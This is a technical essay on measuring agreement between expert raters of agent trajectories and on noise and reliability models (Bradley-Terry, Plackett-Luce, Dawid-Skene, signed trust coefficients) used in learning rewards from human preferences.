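Evaluations of agents usually cover many tasks, with several runs of each. Pooling scores from all the tasks can make alpha far too high. Suppose two raters score two runs of an easy task and two of a hard one. The first rater gives the easy runs 9 and 8 and the hard runs 2 and 1, while the second gives the easy runs 8 and 9 and the hard runs 1 and 2. On each task, the raters disagree about which run was better, yet interval alpha is 0.965 because they agree that the runs of the easy task were better than those of the hard one.

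*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) uses a version of alpha that avoids this. It treats a whole ranking as one value and needs a distance between rankings, such as 1 − tau. Here Do is the average distance between different raters' rankings of the same task, and De is the average distance between rankings of different tasks. Unrelated orders have an average tau of 0, so De should be about 1 and alpha about equal to the mean tau between raters within tasks.

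This works only if the run labels are arbitrary. If run A always comes from the same agent and that agent usually wins, rankings from different tasks will resemble each other, and De will be too small. With a mean tau of 0.8 within tasks and 0.75 between tasks, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.25 = 0.2, even though the experts agree strongly. Shuffling the labels separately for each task solves the problem.

Alpha also depends on the choice of distance. On simulated rankings for 100 tasks, Braylan and colleagues got an alpha of 0.54 with Spearman's rho, 0.49 with Kendall's tau and 0.20 with a tau restricted to the top five places, so a single threshold can't suit all three. They propose reporting the share of observed distances that are smaller than at least 95% of the chance distances, which was 100% for both rho and the full tau. This measure is too coarse for short lists. With five trajectories, two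 rankings meet the 95% standard only if they order at most one pair differently, and in the robot panel only raters 1 and 2 do.

### Disputes about chance

Complaints about alpha and other chance-corrected coefficients have multiplied since 2013, according to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024). The best-known complaint is that alpha can be low even when raters agree almost all the time. Suppose two raters label 100 runs as successes or failures. They agree that 90 are successes, and each calls a different five of the other ten failures. Nominal alpha is −0.05, despite 90% agreement. Similarly, in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators' average scores for the coherence of justifications were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but alpha was −0.04.

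According to his critics Feng and Zhao (2016) in *Do Not Force Agreement*, Krippendorff replies that data with too little variation contain too little information to estimate reliability. This is convincing for the 100 runs, because the two raters never recognised the same failure, so there is no evidence that they can tell failures from successes. Feng and Zhao answer that the paradox also occurs in data that meet Krippendorff's own test for sufficient information.

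They also object that alpha doesn't properly account for task difficulty. Raters presumably guess more on hard tasks, so agreement by luck should be more common there, but an experiment and a simulation found that alpha's estimate of chance agreement was lower for harder tasks. Krippendorff denied that difficulty is relevant to whether researchers can rely on the data. Feng and Zhao use "chance" to mean the result of raters guessing, whereas in Krippendorff's model it means the agreement we would see if the values were unrelated to the units, whatever the raters were thinking.

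Alpha also falls slightly as the sample grows, even if nothing else changes. Feng and Zhao object that it "varies drastically" with sample size, but a formula they cite puts it only (1 − π)/(2n) above Scott's pi, a similar coefficient without the sample-size adjustment. With a pi of 0.5 and 25 units, the difference is 0.01. For two raters, the extra term in the formula linking alpha to rho has the same form, (1 − r)/(2n).

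Complete rankings largely avoid the first paradox, because every rater uses each rank once, so the ranks can't bunch together. But raters then have to separate trajectories that they find equally good, and if they do so arbitrarily, alpha falls even though they don't really disagree. Alpha also can't reflect difficulty here, because the expected disagreement, De, depends only on the numbers of raters and trajectories.

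### Choosing between W, alpha and tau

If every rater has ranked the same trajectories and the question is whether they agree at all, W with a permutation test is enough. Alpha is more useful for graded scores, especially with missing ratings, and for judging whether one rater could replace another. For complete rankings, alpha adds almost nothing to the mean rho, although readers may expect to see it.

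The mean tau is the easiest of the three to interpret. For the robot panel it is 0.47, so two raters picked at random agree on (1 + 0.47)/2, or about 73%, of the pairs of trajectories. Tau is the most relevant figure when researchers turn the rankings into pairwise comparisons to train a reward model, and they can also compute it when the raters' lists only partly overlap. The 0.667 limit is too strict for tau, though, because tau is usually lower than rho for the same rankings, as it is here (0.47 against 0.62).

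## How one utility function can produce differing rankings

W, alpha and tau measure how much raters disagree, but not why. Raters who share a single utility function can still produce different rankings if they make mistakes. A noise model describes these mistakes by assigning a probability to each possible choice or ranking, given the utilities of the trajectories.

### What counts as an error

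In a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, the mistake lies in perception. A rater who watches a trajectory perceives its true utility plus a random error, and prefers whichever trajectory seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(X over Y) = Φ((u(X) − u(Y)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is there because each of the two trajectories brings its own error. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, uses this formula to learn what people want from a robot by asking them to compare pairs of trajectories.

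The Bradley–Terry model, which Kronfeld and colleagues fitted to their students' choices, has a logistic curve instead:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(X) − u(Y)))).

When β = 0, the rater picks either trajectory with equal probability, and as β grows, the rater picks the better one more consistently. The calculations below set β to 1 for every rater, although a researcher can also estimate it separately for each rater.

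The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone curves are nearly the same for small gaps in utility. With σ = 1.2, both give the better trajectory an 88% chance of being preferred at a gap of 2. But at a gap of 5, the Bradley–Terry rater errs about once in 150 comparisons and the Thurstone rater about once in 600. Bıyık chose the logistic (Bradley–Terry) curve for a study where people compared exoskeleton gaits, because noise with heavier tails had worked better in practice.

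The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. The rater picks the best trajectory from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At every step, the probability of picking a trajectory is proportional to e^u:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = Πᵢ e^u(Xᵢ) / (e^u(Xᵢ) + … + e^u(Xₙ)).

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the Plackett-Luce model to describe how experts rank robot trajectories, with a separate set of utilities for each group of experts. The model fills each place in the ranking from the remaining trajectories, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their utilities. If A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67. B then ranks above C with probability 0.73, so a rater puts all three in order of utility only 49% of the time.

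The probability of a ranking depends on whether the rater starts by picking the best trajectory or discarding the worst. In this example, the utility gap between neighbours is the same, but a rater who picks the best first produces the order B, A, C with a probability of 22% and A, C, B with 18%. For a rater who discards the worst first, the probabilities are 18% and 22%.

Plackett–Luce also assumes that the odds of picking X rather than Y don't depend on which other trajectories are in the set. This is doubtful when some trajectories are near-copies of each other. Suppose A and B are equally good, and B′ is a run that looks almost exactly like B. In the model, adding B′ lowers A's chance of coming first from a half to a third, but a rater who can't tell B from B′ would presumably still put A first half the time.

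In the Mallows model, errors are swaps away from a central order:

P(ranking) ∝ e^(−θd),

where d is the number of pairs that the ranking orders differently from the central one. With three trajectories and θ = 1, the central order has a probability of 49%, as before, but B, A, C and A, C, B now both have 18%. The model contains an order but no utilities. Swapping two neighbours that are almost equally good is therefore no more likely than swapping a decent run with the disastrous one just below it, which seems wrong for most panels.

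In the simplest model, the rater knows which trajectory is better but gives the opposite answer with a constant probability ε, however large the difference in utility. This model describes misclicks and lapses of attention well. If a rater compares every pair with error rate ε and starts again whenever the answers contain a cycle, the resulting rankings follow a Mallows model with e^(−θ) = ε/(1 − ε).

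### From utility gaps to agreement

Two independent raters agree on a pair if both are right or both are wrong. If each picks the better trajectory with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under Bradley–Terry this gives:

| Utility gap | Each rater picks the better one | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 61% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 79% |
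| 3 | 95.3% | 91% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99% |

Agreement rises slowly at first as the gap in value between two trajectories grows. At a gap of 1, each rater is right nearly three times out of four, but the raters agree on only 61% of such pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Low agreement may therefore mean only that the trajectories are close in value.

The four raters on the robot panel could easily share one utility function and still disagree as much as they did. Under Plackett–Luce, if the five runs were evenly spaced 0.9 apart on a shared utility function, the average tau between two raters would be 0.47, the same as the panel's. Each rater would give the true order only about one time in six. The two-two split over B and C isn't surprising either, since it would happen in 38% of panels if B and C were equally good and in 23% if the gap between them were 1. This doesn't show that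 the raters do share a utility function.

The same raters would agree far more if the runs were 1.8 apart instead of 0.9, with an average tau of 0.77. The uneven pairs in *Aligning Agents via Planning* probably raised agreement in the same way. A coefficient from one set of trajectories therefore doesn't apply to a set in which the runs are closer together.

If raters err at a constant rate ε, the utility gap between two trajectories doesn't affect how often they agree. When ε is 0.1, two raters agree on 82% of pairs. Real raters probably make both this kind of error and errors that depend on the gap. With the same ε, their agreement would then level off near 82% even when one trajectory is obviously better. Including a few pairs with an obvious answer is an easy way to estimate the constant error rate.

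### Noise and the scale of utility

In the Bradley–Terry formula, β only multiplies the utility gap, so halving every utility and doubling β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Raters with β = 1 who compare runs whose utilities differ by 0.9 therefore give the same distribution of answers as raters with β = 3 who compare runs whose utilities differ by 0.3. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) omits β because scaling the reward has the same effect. In Thurstone's model, changing σ is likewise equivalent to rescaling the utilities.

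More data can't separate β from the gap in value between two runs. If a researcher shows raters the same pair a thousand times, their choices give a very precise estimate of β times the gap, but the researcher still can't tell whether the raters are noisy or the runs are close in value. To separate them, the researcher needs an anchor from outside the choices, such as a pair of runs that everyone knows are identical except for a €10 difference. If raters prefer the better run in that pair 73% of the time, β is 0.1 per euro, and we can express every other gap in euros too.

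Raters' errors can still reveal the relative sizes of gaps in utility, which a ranking by perfect raters would not. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference of 88% implies twice the gap of a preference of 73%. The ratio depends on the model, though. A preference of 99.3% implies five times the gap of a 73% preference under Bradley–Terry but four times under Thurstone, and if the error rate is constant, the percentages don't depend on the size of the gap. Very large gaps are also hard to measure this way. Raters would prefer the self-driving car's safe trip to a crash practically every time, so we couldn't tell from their errors whether the crash was worth −50 or −200.

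The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding the same number to every utility changes no gap. Bıyık fixes the utility of one arbitrary point at 0. When rewards are for single steps, however, adding a constant can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which each move towards a goal earns a reward of −1. If every move earned 1 instead, the best policy would be to stay away from the goal forever. Raters who add up rewards would still compare segments of equal length the same way, so nobody could tell from their answers which version is right.

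### Errors in simulated raters

Researchers who developed early methods for learning from preferences often tested them on simulated raters that never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with more fallible ones. It has two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm. The simulated rater compares two short segments by adding up the task's own reward, and the researchers change one thing at a time:

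| Simulated behaviour | Rule |
|---|---|
| Noise | Bradley–Terry choice with β = 1 |
| Slips | Reverse the correct answer with probability 0.1 |
| Short-sightedness | Multiply a step's reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end |
| Ties | Answer "equal" if the two sums differ by less than a threshold |
| Skipped pairs | Give no answer if both sums are below a threshold |

Only noise and slips can make two copies of the same simulated rater disagree. Short-sighted copies agree perfectly, even when they are wrong. In a segment of 50 steps, a short-sighted rater gives the first half only about 7% of the total weight, so it will prefer a run that starts badly and ends well to one that is steadily good. A patient rater with the same reward function would disagree about that pair every time. If real raters differ in this way, asking them again won't resolve the disagreement, because it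 isn't noise.

The simulated rater skips a pair when both segments are poor, even though each segment has a sum and one is usually higher. Lee and colleagues call these skipped pairs incomparable, but they aren't incomparable in Drago and colleagues' sense.

The researchers trained agents with two existing learning methods. Both methods did fairly well when the raters were perfect, declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did poorly when the raters gave wrong answers. On the task with a four-legged walker, ties and skipped pairs led to better results than perfect answers, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly equal segments makes a tiny difference look important.

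The amount of noise at β = 1 depends on how large a task's rewards are, so an agent that does worse with the noisy rater in one task than in another may simply have had a noisier rater. Three years later, *RIME* (2024) still used simulated raters from the benchmark to test a method for coping with wrong answers. These raters all judge by rewards added up over the segment, so the experiments can't show what happens when people judge by something else.

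### When raters don't add up rewards

Suppose a delivery van is ten moves from its destination. Each move has a reward of −1, except the one that reaches the destination, which has a reward of 50. In one segment the van makes three moves towards the destination, and in another it makes three moves away. Both segments have a summed reward of −3, so a model based on sums predicts that each will be preferred half the time, though presumably almost everyone would prefer the first.

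Knox and colleagues propose that people judge segments by regret instead. Let V be the highest total reward that an agent can still collect from a given state. When chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)).

The van starts with V = 41. Driving towards the destination raises V to 44, so the regret is 41 − (−3 + 44) = 0. Driving away lowers V to 38, so the regret is 6. With less regret counting as better, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first segment a 99.8% chance of being preferred.

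A researcher who assumes the wrong standard will mistake the difference between standards for rater error. Suppose raters judge by regret and make no errors, but regret and summed reward favour different segments in 30% of pairs. If the researcher scores the answers by summed reward, the raters will seem to have a 30% error rate. Two raters with independent errors at that rate would agree on 58% of pairs, but these raters agree on all of them. When raters agree much more often than their estimated error rate predicts, that suggests the model of judgement is wrong.

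To find out which standard people use, Knox and colleagues taught paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game like the one in the later study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. They expressed the rewards in dollars and let participants practise before each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, and dropped all "can't tell" answers, leaving 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

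On answers that the models hadn't been fitted to, the average log loss (lower is better) was 0.69 for coin tosses, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual answers was therefore about 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under both models.

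A more direct test supports the conclusion that summed reward isn't enough. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, participants' preferences still correlated with how much the van's position had improved (a rank correlation of at least 0.3). The researchers could run this test for only two values of that difference, because the others had too few informative pairs.

When the researchers learned reward functions from the preferences, both the regret model and the summed-reward model led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. If anything, the comparison favored summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve its results. But they tested only one simple game, whose rules everyone had just learned, and it's unclear how far the result extends to experts who judge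 complicated tasks.

Labels based on the summed reward of segments don't match human judgements, so *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* simulates preferences over whole runs, where summed reward and regret rarely conflict.

Raters may also care about things that the reward leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot segments with each segment's score displayed above the animation. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring segment because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. Calling those answers errors assumes that the score is right, but clumsiness may be a good reason to prefer the other segment.

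### What raters believe about the agent

A rater who judges an unfinished run has to imagine how it continues. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people extend such runs to a likely outcome and also compare them with the best alternative. Its regret model also assumes that the rater knows what the best possible agent would do. *SP3O* (2026) requires raters to understand only what tends to happen under the policy they are evaluating, which they can learn by watching the segments.

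Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the best possible agent in the regret model with the agent that the rater expects. Two raters with the same utility function can then disagree without either making a mistake, because they expect different agents. Suppose a delivery robot can take a narrow path beside a canal or a longer route by road, and both recordings stop before it arrives. Both raters value arriving by the canal at 10, arriving by road at 6, and falling into the canal at −40. A rater who trusts the robot never to fall prefers the canal, by 10 to 6. A rater who expects it to fall one time in ten values the canal at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 and prefers the road. Raters with these utilities will disagree whenever some put the chance of a fall above 8% and others put it below.

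To test whether beliefs affect real preferences, Dandekar and colleagues had each participant judge 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. In each pair, both cars drove legally along the same path, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had seen no video.

The group that had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than the group that had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. This is the chance that a random member of the first group prefers cautious driving more strongly than a random member of the second, minus the chance of the reverse. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

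The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Of 259 participants, only 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the analysis used 46 per group. It also included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and the videos may have affected which answers those were. More importantly, a crash video may make people both trust the car less and care more about crashes. Participants who saw it wrote more critically about the car's driving, but either effect would lead them to do that. The study shows that what raters have seen of an agent can change their preferences, but it doesn't cleanly separate changes in beliefs from changes in values.

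A simulation held the reward function fixed and varied only raters' beliefs about how often an agent moved at random. These beliefs clearly affected the results. The agent had to reach a goal on a small grid without entering two cliff squares, and in some versions part of its moves were random. When none were, raters who knew this produced an agent with an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 when they thought half its moves were random. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. At the other level, where 10% of moves were random, the agent did better when raters thought none were (3.11, against 1.47 with accurate beliefs).

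Differences in belief can also offset differences in value, so that raters agree on a ranking. The canal is worth 5 to the rater who expects the robot to fall one time in ten and assigns −40 to a fall. Another rater expects a fall only one time in twenty but assigns it −90, so the canal is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, which is also 5. Both prefer the road by the same margin. If a test then shows that the robot falls one time in twenty, the first rater's value for the canal rises to 7.5, which beats the road, while the second rater's stays at 5, so the two now disagree.

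Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Researchers could also ask each rater how often they expect the agent to fail. In the canal example, the two raters would have answered one in ten and one in twenty, showing that they had different reasons for the same ranking.

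## Estimating how reliable each expert is

In the calculations so far, we assumed that every rater's judgments were equally noisy. Real panels mix careful raters with careless ones, and a researcher who could identify the careful ones could give them more weight. We would normally measure a rater's accuracy by comparing their answers with the correct ones, but for trajectories, the raters' answers are often the only evidence of what is correct.

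### Estimating answers and error rates together

In 1979, the statisticians Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed estimating the true answers and each rater's reliability together. Their method, which *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline, describes each rater by the probability of giving each possible answer when a particular answer is true. If a rater compares two trajectories and doesn't favour the left or right position, the only number needed is the probability that the rater prefers the better trajectory.

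The method estimates how probable each answer is, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate each rater's accuracy, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. A majority vote can supply the first set of answers.

The four robot rankings cover ten pairs. The panel splits evenly on B and C and has a majority on the other nine. If every rater gets half a point for the tied pair, the first accuracy estimates are 95% for rater 1, 85% for raters 2 and 3, and 75% for rater 4. Raters 1 and 2, who prefer B to C, now outweigh raters 3 and 4, so the probability that B is better rises to 86%, then to 97% in the next round. The accuracy estimates settle at 100%, 90%, 80% and 70%, and the estimated answers match rater 1's ranking exactly. Rater 1 reaches 100% only because the others never outvoted rater 1. Ten pairs are far too few to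 conclude that rater 1 is infallible, and the pairs within one ranking aren't independent.

With more data, a researcher can learn the raters' accuracies without knowing any answers. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time and their errors are independent. The first two agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The researcher sees only these agreement rates. For a rater with accuracy p, let a = 2p − 1. Then twice the agreement rate between two raters, minus one, is the product of their values of a. The products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so for the first rater a² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which gives a = 0.8 and p = 90%.

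The equation has a second solution, a = −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the researcher has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance. The calculation is also valid only if each pair has one right answer for all raters and the raters' errors are independent. If the second and third raters tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and both look more accurate than they are.

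*RE-PO* (2025) applies the same alternation to training language models. It estimates the probability that each recorded preference is correct and gives doubtful ones less weight.

### Adding reliability to Bradley–Terry

Dawid and Skene's method treats each pair separately, so the estimated answers can form a cycle, and a rater's error rate is the same for an obvious pair as for a close one. Two extensions build reliability into the Bradley–Terry model instead. Write Δ for u(X) − u(Y) and σ for the logistic curve. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues proposed in 2013, gives rater k a probability q of reporting the model's answer, and otherwise reverses it:

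P(X over Y) = q σ(Δ) + (1 − q) σ(−Δ).

The other extension multiplies the utility gap by a coefficient α for each rater:

P(X over Y) = σ(αΔ).

This α is the β of the previous section, except that it differs between raters and can be negative. It describes a different kind of unreliability from Crowd-BT's q. A Crowd-BT rater with q = 0.9 picks the better trajectory 68% of the time at a gap of 1 and 89% at a gap of 5. A rater with α = 0.77 also scores 68% at a gap of 1 but reaches 98% at a gap of 5. So Crowd-BT suits raters who sometimes press the wrong button, and α suits raters who have trouble seeing small differences.

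### Raters who answer in reverse

A rater who thinks that rank 1 means "worst" gives answers that are reversed but still informative, so discarding them wastes data. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents TriTrust-PBRL, a method that can reverse such answers. It learns a reward function from comparisons of trajectories, together with one signed coefficient per rater, called trust.

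Training adjusts α after each comparison by an amount proportional to

(y − σ(αΔ)) Δ,

where y is 1 if the rater preferred X and 0 if the rater preferred Y. Suppose X is better by 2 and α is currently 0.5, so the model expects the rater to choose X 73% of the time. Choosing X pushes α up by 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 units, and choosing Y pushes it down by 1.46. For a rater who chooses X 88% of the time, the average push is upwards until α reaches 1, where the model's prediction is also 88%. A rater who answers at random gets an average push of −0.46, which moves α towards zero. And for a rater who chooses Y 88% of the time, α passes zero and settles at −1. With a negative coefficient, that rater's preference for Y counts as evidence that X is better.

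These average pushes assume fixed utilities. In practice, the method learns the utilities and coefficients together from small random batches of answers, and Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that a random rater's coefficient will always end at zero.

A deeper problem is that the model's predictions depend only on the product αΔ. Reversing the sign of every utility and every coefficient therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged, which is also why the three-rater equation had two solutions. If three raters agree with each other and a fourth always contradicts them, the three could be reliable and the fourth reversed, or the three could be reversed and the fourth reliable.

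Hosseini and colleagues prove that this reversal is the only serious ambiguity if chains of comparisons link all the trajectories, and shared comparisons of unequal trajectories link all the raters with non-zero coefficients. The data then determine the utilities up to a change of unit and zero point, where the unit may be negative, and the coefficients up to the matching change. Scaling the coefficients so that the largest absolute value is 1 fixes the size of the unit but not its sign. The theorem doesn't apply to the experiments, however, because no two raters judged the same pair. The raters were connected only through the reward function that their answers trained.

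To choose the sign, TriTrust-PBRL starts with every trajectory at zero utility and every rater at the same positive coefficient. The first update is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in which every rater counts equally, so the side with more raters determines the direction. Later updates raise the coefficients of raters who agree with that direction and lower those of the others. The resulting sign is correct only if reliable raters outnumber reversed ones, which Hosseini and colleagues call the reliable-majority condition.

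### Simulated tests of the signed coefficient

All the raters in these experiments were simulated. In the first set, four raters each compared 256 pairs from 500 artificial trajectories. A run counted as correct if the learned utilities had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones. Hosseini and colleagues repeated each condition 200 times, starting either from zero utilities or from large random ones:

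| Raters | Correct, starting from zero | Correct, starting from large random utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When three raters were reliable and one was reversed, the reliable raters' coefficients averaged about 0.84 and the reversed rater's averaged about −0.84. With ten raters and every possible mix of the three types, the zero start was correct in about 99% of runs where reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. It did about as well as chance when there were equal numbers of each, and chose the wrong direction when there were more reversed raters than reliable ones.

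Hosseini and colleagues explain the failures in the right-hand column by saying that a large random start points in an arbitrary direction, which later updates reinforce. That would explain failure in about half the runs, but 82% failed, so something else must be moving the learned utilities away from the majority. The practical advice is still sound, since starting with small random utilities worked nearly as well as starting from zero.

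The researchers also trained simulated robots with four raters, one of whom reversed every answer. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL, which uses signed coefficients, reached a final success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME, which filters out individual answers that look wrong, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate, and a standard method that weights all raters equally stayed near zero. On a running task, the returns were about 800 for TriTrust-PBRL and at most 570 for the alternatives. TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was smaller when the fourth rater answered at random. RIME was at a disadvantage in the tests with a reversed rater because its developers didn't build it for that case.

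A rater who is always wrong can be more useful than one who guesses. On a walking task with two reliable raters and two who guessed, the average return after 500 comparisons was 533 when a fifth rater was always wrong and 263 when the fifth guessed. The always-wrong rater was more useful in three of the four tests of this kind, though each condition had only five runs. Raters who reversed their answers only some of the time were less useful, and their coefficients ended near zero or slightly above it.

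On the walking task, Hosseini and colleagues also tried a version that used Crowd-BT's formula. It learned more slowly and levelled off at a return of about 850, compared with 950 for the signed coefficient. The test used only one mix of simulated raters, who followed the signed formula, so it doesn't show which formula is better for human raters.

### Expertise that depends on the trajectories

A single coefficient per rater is crude when experts have specialities. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) define expertise as the ability to judge reliably by one's own preferences, and let it vary with both the rater and the pair being compared. Each of the four raters in their simulation is most reliable on one kind of pair, and less reliable the more a pair differs from that kind. Some pairs fall outside every rater's speciality. For example, if one expert knows how robots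 should behave on pavements and another knows road crossings, neither may be good at comparing a pavement run with a crossing run.

They trained agents on the raters' answers in two ways, asking either a random rater about each pair or the rater with the most expertise on it. On a walking task, the average final reward rose from 259 with random raters to 890 with the most expert ones. On a pole-balancing task it rose from 396 to 756, but the results varied so much across the five runs that the difference wouldn't be significant at the 5% level in a t-test on these figures. Asking mainly about pairs of similar trajectories, which are more likely to fall within one field, gave 950 on walking but only 580 on balancing, perhaps because such pairs are often uninformative.

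The better results depend on knowing each rater's true expertise, which a researcher would not know for real people. Daniels-Koch and Freedman leave estimating it to later work. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025) estimate it from preferences, but for single decisions rather than whole runs. They rule out negative coefficients and use a trusted set of validation answers to decide which version of the trained model to keep. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also lets raters differ in cost, so an algorithm has to decide whom to ask.

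More flexible models of expertise need more data and make disagreement easier to dismiss. If a rater's estimated reliability can be low on exactly the pairs where that rater dissents, the model can attribute every dissenting answer to ignorance. A version of REALM compromises by using one coefficient per rater for each broad type of task, but someone has to choose the types beforehand.

### Several answers to the same query

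The three-rater calculation used raters who had judged the same pairs. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) does something similar for larger groups. It records each answer as +1 or −1, computes the covariance between every two users' answers, and takes the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. This gives each user a weight, which is high for users whose answers vary together with those of other accurate users. A weighted vote then decides each pair. The method assumes that most users share one reward function, and it requires every user to answer every query.

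The users were again simulated. Most of their error rates were between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that Chhan and colleagues cite from an earlier study with people. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of 300 random groups of 7, 11 or 15 users, typically by up to four percentage points. It was also more accurate than the best single user in nearly all the groups. The advantage was largest when users differed a lot in accuracy.

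In another experiment, 15 users judged a one-legged robot. Eleven preferred runs that moved forward faster, and the other four preferred higher jumps. Early in training, when few runs were good at both, a threshold of about zero separated the weights of the two groups. Later the robot learned to do both in the same run, so fast runs usually had high jumps too, and the difference in weights disappeared. The four users had the same objective throughout, so their apparent reliability changed because the set of trajectories did.

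### When there are only two possible answers

REALM models each answer as a mixture of a language model's prediction and a random guess:

P(answer) = β P(model's prediction) + (1 − β)/K,

where K is the number of possible answers and β is the rater's expertise. Comparisons usually have K = 2, and this makes β hard to estimate. If a rater chooses X with probability 0.9, the model may be certain that X is right and the rater may guess a fifth of the time (β = 0.8). Or the rater may never guess and the model may be only 90% sure. With more possible answers, the mistakes help to tell these apart, because guesses spread over all the wrong answers while a real doubt tends to concern one or two of them.

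Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated annotators who were right 90% of the time. They estimated the expertise of such annotators at 0.81 to 0.99 on questions with three to five possible answers, but at 0.28 to 0.44 on questions with two. With two answers, guesses are right half the time, so the formula gives such an annotator an expertise of 0.8, and the estimates were much too low. The estimates still ranked the annotators correctly. These questions were about text and had one label each. Having several raters judge the same trajectories should help, because the difficulty of a pair can't explain all the differences between raters.

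Ghiasvand and colleagues also used labels from real crowd workers, who judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. Individual workers agreed with the reference labels between 9% and 100% of the time, and the researchers kept the 150 best and the 150 worst workers. With one label per comment, modelling expertise raised test accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% for the smaller of two language models. On a data set from trained raters of similar quality, the gain was at most 0.4 percentage points. A panel of comparably skilled experts therefore has little to gain from reliability weights, even if the model used to estimate them is right.

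### The circularity objection

A more basic objection is that these methods measure competence by agreement with a consensus that they estimate from the same answers. They will therefore give a low reliability estimate to a rater who watches carefully and judges consistently, but by a different utility function. Suppose one rater never errs but orders 30% of pairs differently from the consensus because of different values. Another shares the consensus utility but answers wrongly 30% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method estimates 70% accuracy for both.

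Signed coefficients can make this worse. Suppose the faster robot in a set of runs nearly always passes closer to pedestrians. If three raters care about speed and a fourth cares about distance, the fourth disagrees with the others on almost every pair. The fourth rater's coefficient becomes negative, so each preference for a run that kept its distance counts as evidence for speed. The four simulated users who preferred high jumps were in a similar position, since their weights had the opposite sign from the majority's.

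Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their method judges a rater relative to whatever ranking the model has learned so far. Their reliable-majority condition protects against a reversed consensus, but it doesn't help a competent minority. Daniels-Koch and Freedman avoid this problem in their definition, which refers to the rater's own preferences. The problem is harder to avoid in an estimate, because a shared utility function makes the raters' answers comparable.

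The objection is weaker when a question, such as whether the parcel arrived, has a right answer independent of the raters. Ghiasvand and colleagues say that they want to recover a reference label, and that other research treats disagreement as worth preserving. The trade-off between speed and distance has no independent right answer, so a low coefficient there means only that the rater disagrees with most of the others. Researchers can avoid penalizing these raters by modelling them as a group with its own utility function.

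### Evidence from outside the panel

One remedy is to include reference pairs with a known answer. These can determine the overall sign, and Hosseini and colleagues name such external anchors as a direction for future work. Reference pairs can also identify careless raters, but more than a handful of them are needed. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting five out of five right, but less than a 4% chance of getting at least 18 out of 20.

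Outside knowledge can correct a mistaken majority. In one of Ghiasvand and colleagues' simulations, each question had two possible answers, and two of the three annotators chose the wrong one 90% of the time. A language model trained on the answers estimated by Dawid and Skene's method got 35% of the test questions right, worse than guessing, while REALM got 65%. REALM probably did better because the language model could already answer some of the questions correctly, and those answers agreed with the one good annotator's.

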